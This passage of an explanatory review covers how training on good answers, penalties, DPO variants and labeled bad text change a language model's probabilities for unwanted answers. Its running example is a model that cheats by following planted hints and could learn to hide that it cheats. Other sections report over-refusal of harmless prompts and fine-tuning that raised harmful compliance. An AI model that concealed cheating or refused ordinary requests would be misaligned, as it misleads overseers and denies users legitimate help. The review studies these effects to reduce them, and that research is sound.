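$$\Delta \log \pi \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}\, \mathcal{K}\, \mathcal{G}.$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's prediction and the target, which is the derivative calculated above. The similarity term $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much a weight change that moves the training text's logits also moves the other text's logits. $\mathcal{A}$ converts the changes in logits into changes in log-probability and keeps the probabilities summing to one. In the three-answer example, $\mathcal{K}$ is a table with 1 for each answer paired with itself, 0.9 for the good answer paired with the bad one, and 0 for all other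 pairs.

Ren's doctoral thesis illustrates the similarity term with handwritten digits, where learning to label a 4 correctly also makes a network more likely to label a 9 as a 4. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found a similar effect between answers. One DPO step on a single pair also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the preferred one, but had a negligible effect on unrelated answers.

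### What repeated steps change

The bad answer's gain in the example is temporary. The table continues the calculation with the same step size.

| Steps | Good answer (overlap 0.9) | Bad answer (overlap 0.9) | Bad answer (no overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

With the overlap, the bad answer peaks after two steps and takes seven to fall below its starting probability. Reducing it to less than 5% takes more than a hundred steps, compared with eight when there is no overlap. The reason is that, for an overlap $k$, each step increases the logarithm of the ratio of good to bad by

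$$(1-k)\,(1 - \pi_{\text{good}} + \pi_{\text{bad}}).$$

At the same probabilities, an overlap of 0.9 therefore makes the two answers separate at a tenth of the speed. If the overlap were 1, they would never separate, and training would take all the probability from the other answers and leave the good answer at about 29% and the bad one at about 71%.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a thesis, reports a similar rise and fall in real language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Ren trained the models on the preferred answers to 5,000 prompts from a preference dataset. For 500 of those prompts, he tracked the probabilities of other answers as well. Rephrasings of the preferred answer became more likely at first and less likely later. Ungrammatical answers, such as the preferred answer with its words scrambled, became less likely from the start, presumably because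 they are too different from the preferred answer for training on it to make them more likely.

Ren attributes the turning point to two opposing effects. An answer's similarity to the target raises its probability, while the requirement that probabilities sum to one lowers it. As the model becomes confident in the target, the gap $\mathcal{G}$ shrinks and the first effect weakens, so the answer's probability falls.

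But the 500 prompts were part of the training data, which the models went through several times. The later fall shows what happens to alternatives while a model memorizes one answer. It is weaker evidence that bad answers become rarer on new prompts, which is what a developer wants.

### Bad answers that became more likely

In a pilot experiment, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024, *ORPO*) found that plain SFT can make both good and bad answers more likely. They trained OPT-350M, a small pretrained model, only on the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset that has a chosen and a rejected response for each prompt. The log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose along with those of the chosen ones, and were sometimes higher.

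Hong and colleagues blame the rise in the probability of bad answers on the lack of a direct penalty in the SFT loss. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient does push down the logit of every option except the target. Their observation that training moved the model toward the domain of dialogue explains more. A model that has only been pretrained gives very little probability to any assistant-like reply, good or bad, and both kinds become more likely as it learns the style.

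Training on good answers can make bad ones more likely even while the model is learning to choose better, because the probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model opens its reply in the style of an assistant 10% of the time and continues badly in 70% of those cases. Training then raises the 10% to 50% and lowers the 70% to 30%. The share of all replies that are bad and in the style of an assistant rises from 7% to 15%, although the model is now less than half as likely to continue badly after such an opening.

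The effect also occurs in larger models and in models already trained to chat. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found it in Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B, on prompts held out from training. The Mistral model had already been fine-tuned on conversations written by GPT-3.5, so it didn't need to learn the basic style of an assistant. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) found it in Llama-2-70b-chat, on grade-school math problems. SFT on the chosen solutions also raised the log-probabilities of the rejected ones, and the two stayed close. This isn't surprising, since two solutions to the same problem usually share most of their steps and wording.

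These measurements track particular texts that somebody wrote or sampled in advance, and the probability of any long text is tiny. Even if a rejected answer becomes a thousand times more likely, users may still never see it. How often a model behaves badly depends on the total probability of *all* bad answers, which can fall while the ones in the dataset become more likely. The experiments therefore show that SFT doesn't reliably make a given bad answer less likely, but they don't show that the models behaved worse.

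### Right and wrong options in multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice questions avoid part of this problem because they have only a few options to compare. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) uses ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. One question asks which substance is a compound. The right answer is table salt, and one of the wrong options is salt water.

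Mistral-7B initially chose the right option for 60% of the test questions. Supervised fine-tuning on 6,615 other questions with their correct answers raised its accuracy to 66%. Doubling the number of correct answers in the training data typically added less than one percentage point.

Hamdan and Yuret then trained a separate copy of the original model on the same number of questions paired with wrong answers. They scored each option by subtracting its log-likelihood under this copy from its log-likelihood under the copy trained on correct answers. Accuracy rose to 81%. Much of the gain came from very few examples, with the increase from 64 to 128 wrong answers adding nearly 15 points.

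To find out why training on correct answers helped so little, researchers measured how it changed the likelihood of different texts after the test questions. Correct answers became more likely and irrelevant text became less likely, but plausible wrong answers became only slightly less likely. Presumably, many of the changes that make "table salt" more likely also raise the likelihood of "salt water", but not of a phrase like "is playing the piano".

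Two other models also gained little from training on correct answers. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, SFT raised accuracy on ARC from 63.7% to 64.1%, and adding the copy trained on wrong answers raised it to 80.6%. SFT on correct answers lowered this model's accuracy from 84.6% to 83.6% on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the best continuation of a short text.

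However, the 81% doesn't measure how well a model would answer questions after training with negative examples. The method only scores supplied options, and Hamdan and Yuret say it would be hard to use for generating text. It also never penalizes a wrong answer during training. The copy trained on wrong answers learns them with the ordinary SFT loss, and the subtraction happens only when the two copies score an option. The method depends on spillover, in which learning some wrong answers makes the copy assign higher likelihoods to other wrong ones.

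It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from information about which answers are wrong. When Hamdan and Yuret replaced the wrong answers with unrelated text from HellaSwag, accuracy still reached 70%, higher than with correct answers alone. Subtracting any second model's score may help by correcting for how common an option's wording is. A language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong continuations, so the copy trained on them could learn to recognize their style. The more relevant finding here, that plausible wrong answers became barely less likely under SFT, doesn't depend on the subtraction.

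### A good answer to the wrong prompt

Later work has studied related kinds of spillover in newer and larger models. A good answer to one prompt can be a bad answer to another, and SFT may make the model more likely to give that answer to both.

For example, training a model to refuse harmful prompts can also make it refuse harmless ones. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with up to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions with good answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with polite refusals. Two of the models then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, but all three also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as "how to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% during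 training.

Lu and colleagues measured the similarity term for the first token of the reply, which largely determines whether the model refuses. The term was high between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes, and it stayed fairly stable throughout SFT. Training on refusals therefore kept raising the refusal rate on both kinds of prompt without teaching the model to tell them apart.

They reduced this problem by training the model's intermediate layers to represent harmful prompts and their look-alikes differently before using SFT to teach it to refuse. This extra stage needs harmfulness labels for the prompts, but no examples of bad answers. A developer may therefore be able to reduce the overlap between the representations directly instead of penalizing the answers that result from it.

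Ren found a related effect when measuring how likely the model was to answer one question with the training answer to another. These mismatched answers kept becoming more likely throughout training, without the later fall seen in rephrasings. Their probability rose because they resembled the correct answer and because the model also trained on them with their own questions. Ren suggests that this could explain some hallucinations, such as code that uses a nonexistent scikit-learn function called "fscore" because people use that name when discussing F1 scores. However, Ren did not test whether the models hallucinated more.

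Unwanted behavior can also increase across quite different situations. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied 24 traits, such as cooperation and power-seeking, in two models with 9 billion parameters and one with 120 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 50 demonstrations of one trait and scored its answers for all the other traits. Demonstrations of cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations on their scale, averaged over the three models. Demonstrations of virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56.

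These were among the largest effects on undesirable traits. Across all the methods they tried, including prompting and RL, other traits typically shifted about a quarter as much as the target trait. They ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so individual results could be partly chance.

Similarity between traits explains only part of this spillover. Models also changed in characteristic ways regardless of the training target, and in Qwen3.5-9B these changes moved the model back toward its pretrained version. So some bad behavior may return because further training of any kind partly undoes the earlier assistant training.

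The meaning of the good examples also doesn't reliably predict their side effects. For example, training on demonstrations of cooperation lowered agreeableness, although the two go together in people. When Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast the effects of SFT, its best predictions correlated with the results at about 0.35. The effects of the same SFT on other models correlated with the results at 0.71. Developers can therefore better predict what a set of good examples will do by training another model on it than by reasoning from the examples' content.

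### When should good answers be enough?

The gradient and the experiments suggest that good answers should be enough under certain conditions. The training prompts need to include the situations where the fault occurs, because raising the probability of the good answer directly lowers that of the bad one only in those situations. The network also needs to represent the good and bad answers differently enough, or training will make both more likely. Finally, training must continue long enough to get past any initial rise in the bad answer's probability.

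The remaining condition is that the targets cover the answers the model is likely to give. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* tested a version of this by rewarding answers based on their length. When the best answers were close to the average length, and so already likely under the starting model, SFT on the preferred answers did about as well as DPO. When the best answers were as short as possible, and so unlikely, DPO did much better. DPO also did better on two ordinary preference datasets.

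The number of possible answers matters too. In a toy problem where each answer was a sequence of ten tokens, a contrastive method, which also lowers the probability of worse answers, beat training on only the best samples. With one-token answers, training on the best samples did better when the best answers were already likely. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* suggests this is because there are far fewer possible answers. A few good examples can then account for most of what the model might say.

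Long answers are harder to cover because SFT trains the model to predict each token from the target answer's earlier tokens. Suppose the cheating model sometimes begins by saying that the senior researcher must be right, and none of the target answers begins this way. Training can make this opening less likely, but the data contain no example of how to continue after it. If the model still produces the opening, it may be almost as likely to cheat as before.

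The multiple-choice cheating models seem well suited to SFT by these standards. Developers can find prompts with planted hints, the model already gives the right answer some of the time, and the final answer is one of a few letters. Honest and cheating answers share much of their reasoning, but this matters less at the final letter, where a higher probability for D leaves less for E.

The conditions under which training on good answers makes bad ones less likely resemble those required for preemption, though none of these papers draws the comparison. In both cases, the good form has to appear where the bad one was a real alternative, and repetition strengthens the effect.

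Preemption depends on the two forms having the same meaning, but in a network, similarity can also make the unwanted form more likely, as it did for "laughed me". A good answer therefore has to be able to replace the bad one but differ from it enough for training to separate them.

People also infer less from the absence of a behavior when something else explains that absence, but the SFT gradient pushes down the cheating answer's logit regardless of why the training answer is honest. Even if every training prompt included an instruction to ignore hints, SFT could still remove the cheating on those prompts, though not necessarily on others.

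## What does an explicit negative signal add, and what does it cost?

In the three-answer example, one step of training on the good answer raised the bad one from 0.50 to 0.55, because the two answers had an overlap of 0.9. A developer who also has the bad answer, marked as bad, can train against it directly, with or without training on the good answer at the same time.

Before accounting for the overlap between the good and bad answers, a push toward the good answer changes the logits of the good answer, the bad answer and the others by +0.8, −0.5 and −0.3. A push away from the bad answer changes them by +0.2, −0.5 and +0.3. A paired step applies both pushes, for a total of +1, −1 and 0. The overlap then adds 0.9 of each answer's change to the other's, which cancels the part they share, so the good answer's logit rises by $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ and the bad answer's falls by 0.1.

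A penalty on the bad answer alone changes the good answer's logit by $0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = -0.25$, the bad answer's by $0.9 \times 0.2 - 0.5 = -0.32$, and the other answers' by +0.3. The bad answer becomes less likely than after a paired step, but the good answer also becomes less likely than it was before the penalty. The lost probability goes to the other answers, and nobody has checked whether those are any better.

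| Training | Good / bad / others after 1 step | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer only | 0.25 / 0.55 / 0.20 | 0.39 / 0.52 / 0.08 |
| Paired step | 0.23 / 0.46 / 0.31 | 0.35 / 0.33 / 0.32 |
| Penalty only | 0.17 / 0.39 / 0.44 | 0.002 / 0.002 / 0.996 |

After ten steps, paired training and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the good answer alone both bring the good answer's probability to 0.53. But the bad answer's probability is 0.18 with paired training and 0.42 with SFT. Paired training takes 19 steps to get the bad answer below 0.05, while SFT takes more than a hundred.

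### The paired step in DPO

DPO takes paired steps of this kind. Let $\Delta$ be the logarithm of the good answer's change factor minus that of the bad answer's. The gradient of the DPO loss is then

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big].$$

The bracket is the paired step, and the factor in front sets its size. The factor starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks slowly as the gap between the answers widens. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it is still about 40% of its starting value when $\Delta$ reaches 14, although the probability of the good answer relative to the bad one has by then grown by a factor of more than a million.

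Pairs also help when answers are long. If two answers begin with the same words, those words contribute equally to both terms and cancel. If the honest and cheating answers to the MIT prompt share their opening reasoning word for word, DPO acts only from the point where they first differ. A penalty on the whole cheating answer would also lower the probability of the sound reasoning toward D that comes before the E.

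### Penalties without a floor

The simplest penalty is gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the SFT loss. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) argues for using it on harmful behavior. Bad examples are cheap because users report them and testers can find more automatically, while good answers often come from paid writers. A penalty also lowers the probability of the harmful words directly, whereas good examples do so only as a side effect. And one harmful reply may lose a user's trust, even after many good ones. Yao and colleagues would therefore accept nonsense in reply to a harmful prompt if the developer has few resources.

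In tests on OPT-1.3B, a small pretrained model, gradient ascent with harmful answers as the negatives produced nonsense. After about 200 batches, the loss on those answers had passed 60, meaning the model gave them almost no probability. It still answered harmful prompts harmfully, because penalizing particular texts leaves many other harmful texts available. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when its replies to harmful prompts were blank space. Replies to ordinary prompts also got worse. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, one model repeated a formatting label over and over.

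Yao and colleagues therefore added two terms to the penalty. One trains the model to answer harmful prompts with unrelated text, and the other keeps its behavior on ordinary prompts close to the original. They report that this aligned the model better than reinforcement learning from human feedback did, with 2% of the computing time. That comparison favors their method because they count an irrelevant reply to a harmful prompt as a success. The full method also needs positive examples, in the form of ordinary prompts with acceptable answers, to keep the model usable.

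Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this breakdown catastrophic collapse. They used TOFU, a test in which a model has learned invented biographies of 200 authors and must forget some of them. Under gradient ascent, forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, while the model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero. This happens because gradient ascent pushes down the bad answer's logit with strength $1 - \pi(y^- \mid x)$, which approaches 1 as the answer becomes rare, so the penalty is strongest when there is almost nothing left to remove.

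The unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-\pi)$, fixes this by multiplying the gradient-ascent step by $\pi/(1-\pi)$. Zhang and colleagues take another route. They drop the good answer from the DPO loss, which leaves negative preference optimization, or NPO:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

Its gradient is the gradient-ascent step times $2\pi^\beta/(\pi^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$. For a bad answer that starts at 0.5, and with $\beta$ set to 1, the three penalties have these strengths:

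| Bad answer's current probability | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

A smaller $\beta$ makes NPO's weight fall more slowly, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, the parameters' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. On TOFU, NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when the model had to forget half or more of the training data, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth.

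Even with the better weighting, the penalty does not train the model to say that it doesn't know, as one of their examples shows. The model had to forget the name of Hina Ameen, a geology author born in Karachi. Gradient ascent, combined with ordinary training on the biographies to keep, made it answer "narr narr narr". When NPO replaced gradient ascent, the model gave a fluent but false answer, "Adeel Ahmed Riaz". Yao and colleagues argue that it is better for a model to give no answer than a wrong one, and by that standard the gibberish is arguably the safer failure.

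### Squeezing

Penalizing an answer that is already rare can harm good answers that have nothing in common with it. In an invented example where the answers don't overlap, a model gives its most likely answer with probability 0.70, a good answer with 0.20, a bad answer with 0.001, and all others together with 0.099. One gradient-ascent step of size 1 on the bad answer raises each other answer's logit by that answer's own probability. The most likely answer therefore gains most and rises to 0.80, while the good answer falls to 0.14. The bad answer's probability falls by less than 0.001.

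Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect and used it to explain why running DPO for too long on a fixed set of pairs makes even the preferred answers less likely. In a paired DPO step, the pushes on all other answers cancel only if each answer is a single option. Real answers diverge after a few words, and from then on the penalty acts on contexts that occur only in the rejected answer, where no matching push offsets it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, traces the damage to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model has already learned to avoid. The loss on such pairs is small, but the negative part of their gradient can stay large.

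Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, ran DPO on Pythia-410M with pairs from HH-RLHF and tracked log-probabilities relative to the model before DPO. The rejected answers fell by 26.35 and the preferred ones by 11.90. The gap widened by 14.45, so the training looked successful, but the preferred answers had become about 150,000 times less likely. Unrelated answers fell by 27.55, even more than the rejected ones, while the model's most probable responses gained 5.85.

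Their remedy, Gate-DPO, weakens the penalty once a rejected answer has become rare. It takes the geometric mean $s$ of the probabilities of the answer's tokens and multiplies the answer's term in the DPO loss by

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big).$$

The gate lets through about 99% of the term when the average token probability is 20%, half at 10%, and less than 2% at 2%. With the gate, the log-probability of preferred answers rose by 1.17 instead of falling, while that of unrelated answers fell by only 1.42 and that of rejected answers fell by 7.31. The gap between preferred and rejected answers was smaller than without the gate, at 8.48, but the rejected answers were still about 1,500 times less likely than before.

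With the gate, the preferred answers gained probability in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried. Squeezing was less consistent. In LLaMA-7B, ordinary DPO lowered the preferred answers by only 0.06 on the same data and raised them on a second dataset. A variant called Cal-DPO, which ties each answer's reward to a fixed target, also raised the preferred answers, by 1.03, without a gate. Extending the SFT stage before DPO, a remedy Ren and Sutherland had proposed, left them 12.20 lower on Pythia-410M. It is less clear whether raising these probabilities improves the replies. The gated models won between 52% and 69% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, but on only 30 prompts.

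### When two refusals make a model comply

Razin and colleagues found that likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less likely during training, has another cause besides the rarity of the rejected answer. A model stores a vector for each token. Training it to prefer one token over another also boosts any third token to the extent that its vector aligns with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. This is how training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can lead it to answer "Yes".

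Suppose, with invented numbers, that each word's vector records how negative the word is and how ordinary it is as a one-word reply. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), which is the vector for "Yes". The pair was meant to teach a mild preference for one way of declining over another, but because "Never" is more negative than "No", moving away from it also moves toward agreement.

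For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score for how likely a pair is to cause displacement. They sum the model's internal vectors along each answer, then subtract the good answer's overlap with itself from its overlap with the bad answer. In the three-answer example, the score is $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$, so the good answer gains probability. The score is often positive when the bad answer is much longer, because more vectors go into its sum. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and the good answers lost more probability when the scores were higher. Earlier work had blamed similar wording in the two answers, but that similarity did not predict the loss.

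They then tried to make two assistants refuse unsafe prompts more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge marked refusals as better than compliance. The models were already fairly safe, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. In those cases, a reward model picked the better one. Training on these pairs with DPO instead cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

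The refusal rate dropped even though training had not rewarded compliance. Most of the rejected answers were acceptable refusals, and making them less likely also made the preferred refusals less likely. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO raised the refusal rate as intended. Adding an SFT term on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less.

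This seems to conflict with Hamdan and Yuret's finding that plausible wrong answers, or near misses, teach a model more than obviously wrong ones. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) even trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, for use as negatives. Both findings can be true, because a near miss resembles the good answer in most respects but differs in the one that matters, as "salt water" differs from "table salt". Two refusals differ only in style. Razin and colleagues' score tends to be lower for a refusal paired with a harmful answer than for two refusals, even though the refusal and the harmful answer respond to the same prompt. Useful negatives are close to the good answers in subject but clearly different from them in the model's representations, and a developer can check for that difference before training.

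### Strings the model has met only as negatives

A penalty has to refer to the thing it forbids, so the model may learn about that thing from the penalty. A 2023 experiment tested this with Pythia-160M and made-up passwords, each a string of 16 tokens from a set of 26. DPO training showed the model 2,560 passwords 60 times each, always as the rejected answer after the word "regular". Further training then taught the model to produce 95% of these passwords after the word "reverse", but never presented the other 128 as something to produce.

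After "reverse", the tokens of those 128 passwords nevertheless became 13% more likely than chance, on average over eight runs. The model had stored something about the forbidden strings and could use it in a new context. The effect is tiny. Over 16 tokens, it makes a password about seven times as likely as a blind guess, which is still far too unlikely for the model ever to write one out. It also appeared only in some models, and only when half of the network stayed fixed during part of the training. This is weak evidence about today's much larger models, but it shows that a penalty can teach a model a text while suppressing it.

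### Learning from wrong answers only

The best evidence that penalties can work on their own comes from mathematics. Zhu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write eight solutions to each of 7,500 problems and used a program to check the final answers. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning that either only rewarded right solutions or only penalized wrong ones. The table gives the share of test problems the model answered correctly in one attempt, and in at least one of 256 attempts.

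| Training | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% |

A model trained only with penalties for wrong answers gained almost as much as one that was also rewarded for right answers. It could also still solve as wide a range of problems, whereas a model trained only on right solutions could no longer solve some problems it had occasionally solved before. On AIME 2025, a harder competition, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 46.7% to 53.3% with penalties alone and fell to 43.3% with right solutions alone. The test has only 30 problems, so these changes amount to two more problems solved and one fewer, respectively.

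Gradient ascent wrecked the models of Yao and colleagues, but penalties helped here, partly because the model could already produce good alternatives. Before this training, it solved 63% of the problems at the first attempt, so when a wrong step lost probability, much of it went to right ones. A second experiment supports this reading. Qwen3-4B solved 94.5% of the problems in a mode in which it reasons at length before it answers. After training on wrong answers alone, it reached 94.0% without that mode, whereas training on right answers alone did not improve it. The penalties apparently uncovered an ability that the model already had.

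The effect of a penalty also depends on where the wrong answers come from. Zhu and colleagues penalized only answers the model had just written. An answer with a probability of 0.001 comes up about once in a thousand attempts, so training rarely penalizes answers that are already rare, and the squeezing in the example above hardly arises. Once the model stops making a mistake, the penalties for it stop too. With a fixed set of bad answers, like those Yao and colleagues used, the penalties can continue after the model has stopped giving those answers.

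Wrong solutions also contain much ordinary wording and correct algebra, and the penalty applies to every token equally. The factor $1 - \pi$ in the gradient protects this correct material. A token the model gives 99% probability gets a push of only 0.01, whereas a doubtful step at 40% gets one of 0.6.

This protection faded, and performance declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps. Training on both right and wrong answers, with right ones given a tenth of the weight, avoided the decline and matched the best first-attempt score of any method, 76.6%. Zhu and colleagues worked only with Qwen models, which are known for strong reasoning, and caution that other models may have less existing ability to draw on.

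### The same penalty at different stages

A penalty that helps when used alone may do something else inside a method that also rewards good answers. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang and colleagues separate the two parts by looking back from the end of training. They collect the answers that the finished model gives to new prompts, return to earlier checkpoints, and ask whether a small step on one part of the loss would have made those final answers more likely. With $L_{\text{end}}$ as the SFT loss on the final answers, the score for a part $L$ is

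$$\delta = \nabla L_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla L.$$

A positive score means the step leads toward the final answers. Because gradients add, the pushes toward good answers and away from bad ones get separate scores. PPO, in the table, is a reinforcement-learning method that is older than GRPO and scores individual tokens.

| Method | Push toward good answers | Push away from bad answers |
|---|---|---|
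| NPO | (none) | Toward the final answers |
| DPO, prompts like the training data | Toward | No clear effect |
| DPO, prompts from another dataset | Toward early, away later | Away early, toward later |
| PPO and GRPO | Toward | Away |

The NPO result is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' claim that penalties alone can move a model in a definite direction. In DPO, the preferred answers drive learning on familiar prompts. The rejected answers begin to influence the model only late in training and on unfamiliar prompts, which may partly explain why DPO tends to generalize better than SFT. In PPO and GRPO, the positive and negative signals oppose each other throughout training.

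A push away from the final answers may still be useful. When Wang and colleagues removed the negative part from early DPO, or the positive part from late DPO, the models won fewer comparisons. They suggest that in reinforcement learning the penalties keep the model exploring alternatives. That would fit the mathematics results, where training on right answers alone narrowed the model's range and training on wrong ones did not. But the score measures agreement with the model's answers at the end of training, and doesn't measure whether those answers are good. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether the exploration finds anything better.

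They also built versions of all three composite methods that vary the strength of the penalty during training. Their DPO variant, for instance, moves gradually from positive to negative updates. Averaged over three runs, these versions scored higher than the standard methods on every task tested. Some of the gain may come from the extra settings that a schedule adds to tune, but the result is still evidence against keeping the weight of negative feedback constant.

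### What a penalty leaves open

A penalty can be applied to the exact answer to avoid, even when nobody has a good answer to offer. It can also mark a case just outside the permitted range, like the number 8 in Gold's game, which no collection of good examples contains. A demonstration can't single out a wrong answer, and training on it can even make a wrong answer more likely if that answer resembles the demonstrated one.

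A penalty alone doesn't specify what the model should produce instead, so the output depends on the model's existing preferences. This worked for mathematics problems that the model could mostly solve, but elsewhere it led to blank space or an invented geologist. Developers therefore seldom use a penalty alone. When He and colleagues applied gradient ascent to their cheating models, they combined it with ordinary training on clean questions.

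A penalty also doesn't show why an answer is bad. The cheating answer to the MIT prompt mentions the hint and then ends on E, so a model penalized for it could learn not to follow the hint, not to answer E, or not to mention the hint. If it learned the last of these, it would keep cheating and stop admitting it. Pairing the bad answer with an honest one that also mentions the hint but answers D removes most of this ambiguity, because both answers mention the hint but choose different letters.

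## Can bad examples be taught as labeled text instead of penalized?

Unlike a penalty, a text can include an explanation of what was wrong with the cheating answer to the MIT prompt. It can present that answer, add that E is wrong because a researcher's opinion is not evidence, and then give D as the answer.

SFT on a text that correctly labels an answer as wrong is formally training on a positive example, because the text itself is good. The negative evidence is in the text's content, much as "yes, those are mice" gives a child evidence about "mouses" without mentioning it. But the loss doesn't force the model to apply that information.

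### A label as a switch

The simplest labeled text starts with a marker that means "good" or "bad". Suppose a developer trains the cheating model on 1,000 honest answers marked good and 1,000 cheating answers marked bad. A perfect learner would then always follow the hint after the bad marker and never after the good one. If there is no marker, it has to allow for both:

$$\pi(E \mid x) = P(\text{good})\,\pi(E \mid x, \text{good}) + P(\text{bad})\,\pi(E \mid x, \text{bad}) = 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5.$$

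So the labels stop the cheating only if the developer also puts the good marker before every answer the model gives users. The model can still cheat, and would do so if given the bad marker.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this method, known as conditional training, by pretraining models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. In one task, a classifier scored each sentence of the training text for toxicity, and the score determined whether the sentence got a good or bad marker. The same classifier then rated the finished models' output for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, when the model was prompted with the good marker.

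They also tried filtering, which discards the bad documents and so leaves only positive examples. It ranked first or second at reducing unwanted text in all three tasks. But in the other two tasks, not revealing personal information and following a Python style guide, filtering reduced the models' general ability more than any other method did. The main reason to label bad text instead of filtering it out is therefore that the model can still learn other things from it.

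Labels worked less well on models that had already learned the fault. For personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout pretraining, 0.0018 when they started halfway, and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth. All the models were also vulnerable to deliberate attack. When another model searched for prompts that would bring out bad text, the scores kept rising through all ten rounds.

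Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used a similar idea in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They inserted a tag into harmful passages of the pretraining text. When the trained model writes, a search procedure steers it away from words that make the tag likely to follow. Combined with filtered data, rewritten data and examples of refusals, this method cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%, so the tag accounts for only part of the drop. They also found that when a model learns the tag only during fine-tuning, the effect is lost after further fine-tuning on harmless data, which is a problem for using labels to remove an existing fault.

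### Failed attempts as training data

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Failure*, added labels when fine-tuning models that were already assistants. They collected successful and failed attempts by GPT-3.5 to solve school mathematics problems with a calculator. They labeled each attempt by adding a request to the question, for a correct solution if the attempt had succeeded and an incorrect one if it had failed. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat 7B on the labeled attempts and always requested a correct solution when testing it.

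| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy with 2,000 successes | Accuracy with 5,000 successes | Faulty tool calls (2,000 successes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 55.9% | 64.2% | 3.6% |
| Plus 10,000 failures, unlabeled | 63.4% | 65.0% | 10.5% |
| Plus 10,000 failures, labeled | 64.6% | 67.4% | 7.9% |

With 2,000 successes, adding labeled failures raised accuracy by 8.7 points and adding unlabeled failures raised it by 7.5, so most of the gain came from imitating the failures as if they were good examples. This makes sense if many of them were reasonable attempts with a mistake. When the failures came from a fine-tuned Llama 2 model instead of GPT-3.5, accuracy fell to 52.7%, lower than with no failures.

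The meaning of the labels hardly mattered. Accuracy was 63.6% with the labels "correct" and "incorrect", 63.3% with the two swapped, and 64.0% with random strings. The labels evidently helped by distinguishing the two kinds of attempt, and didn't need to indicate which kind was bad.

The last column matters most for someone trying to remove a behavior. About 15% of the tool calls in the data with failures were faulty. Labeling the failures reduced how often the model learned to make such calls, but the model trained on labeled failures still made more than twice as many as the one trained on successes alone, even though the prompt asked for a correct solution. The labeled failures did make the model better at mathematics.

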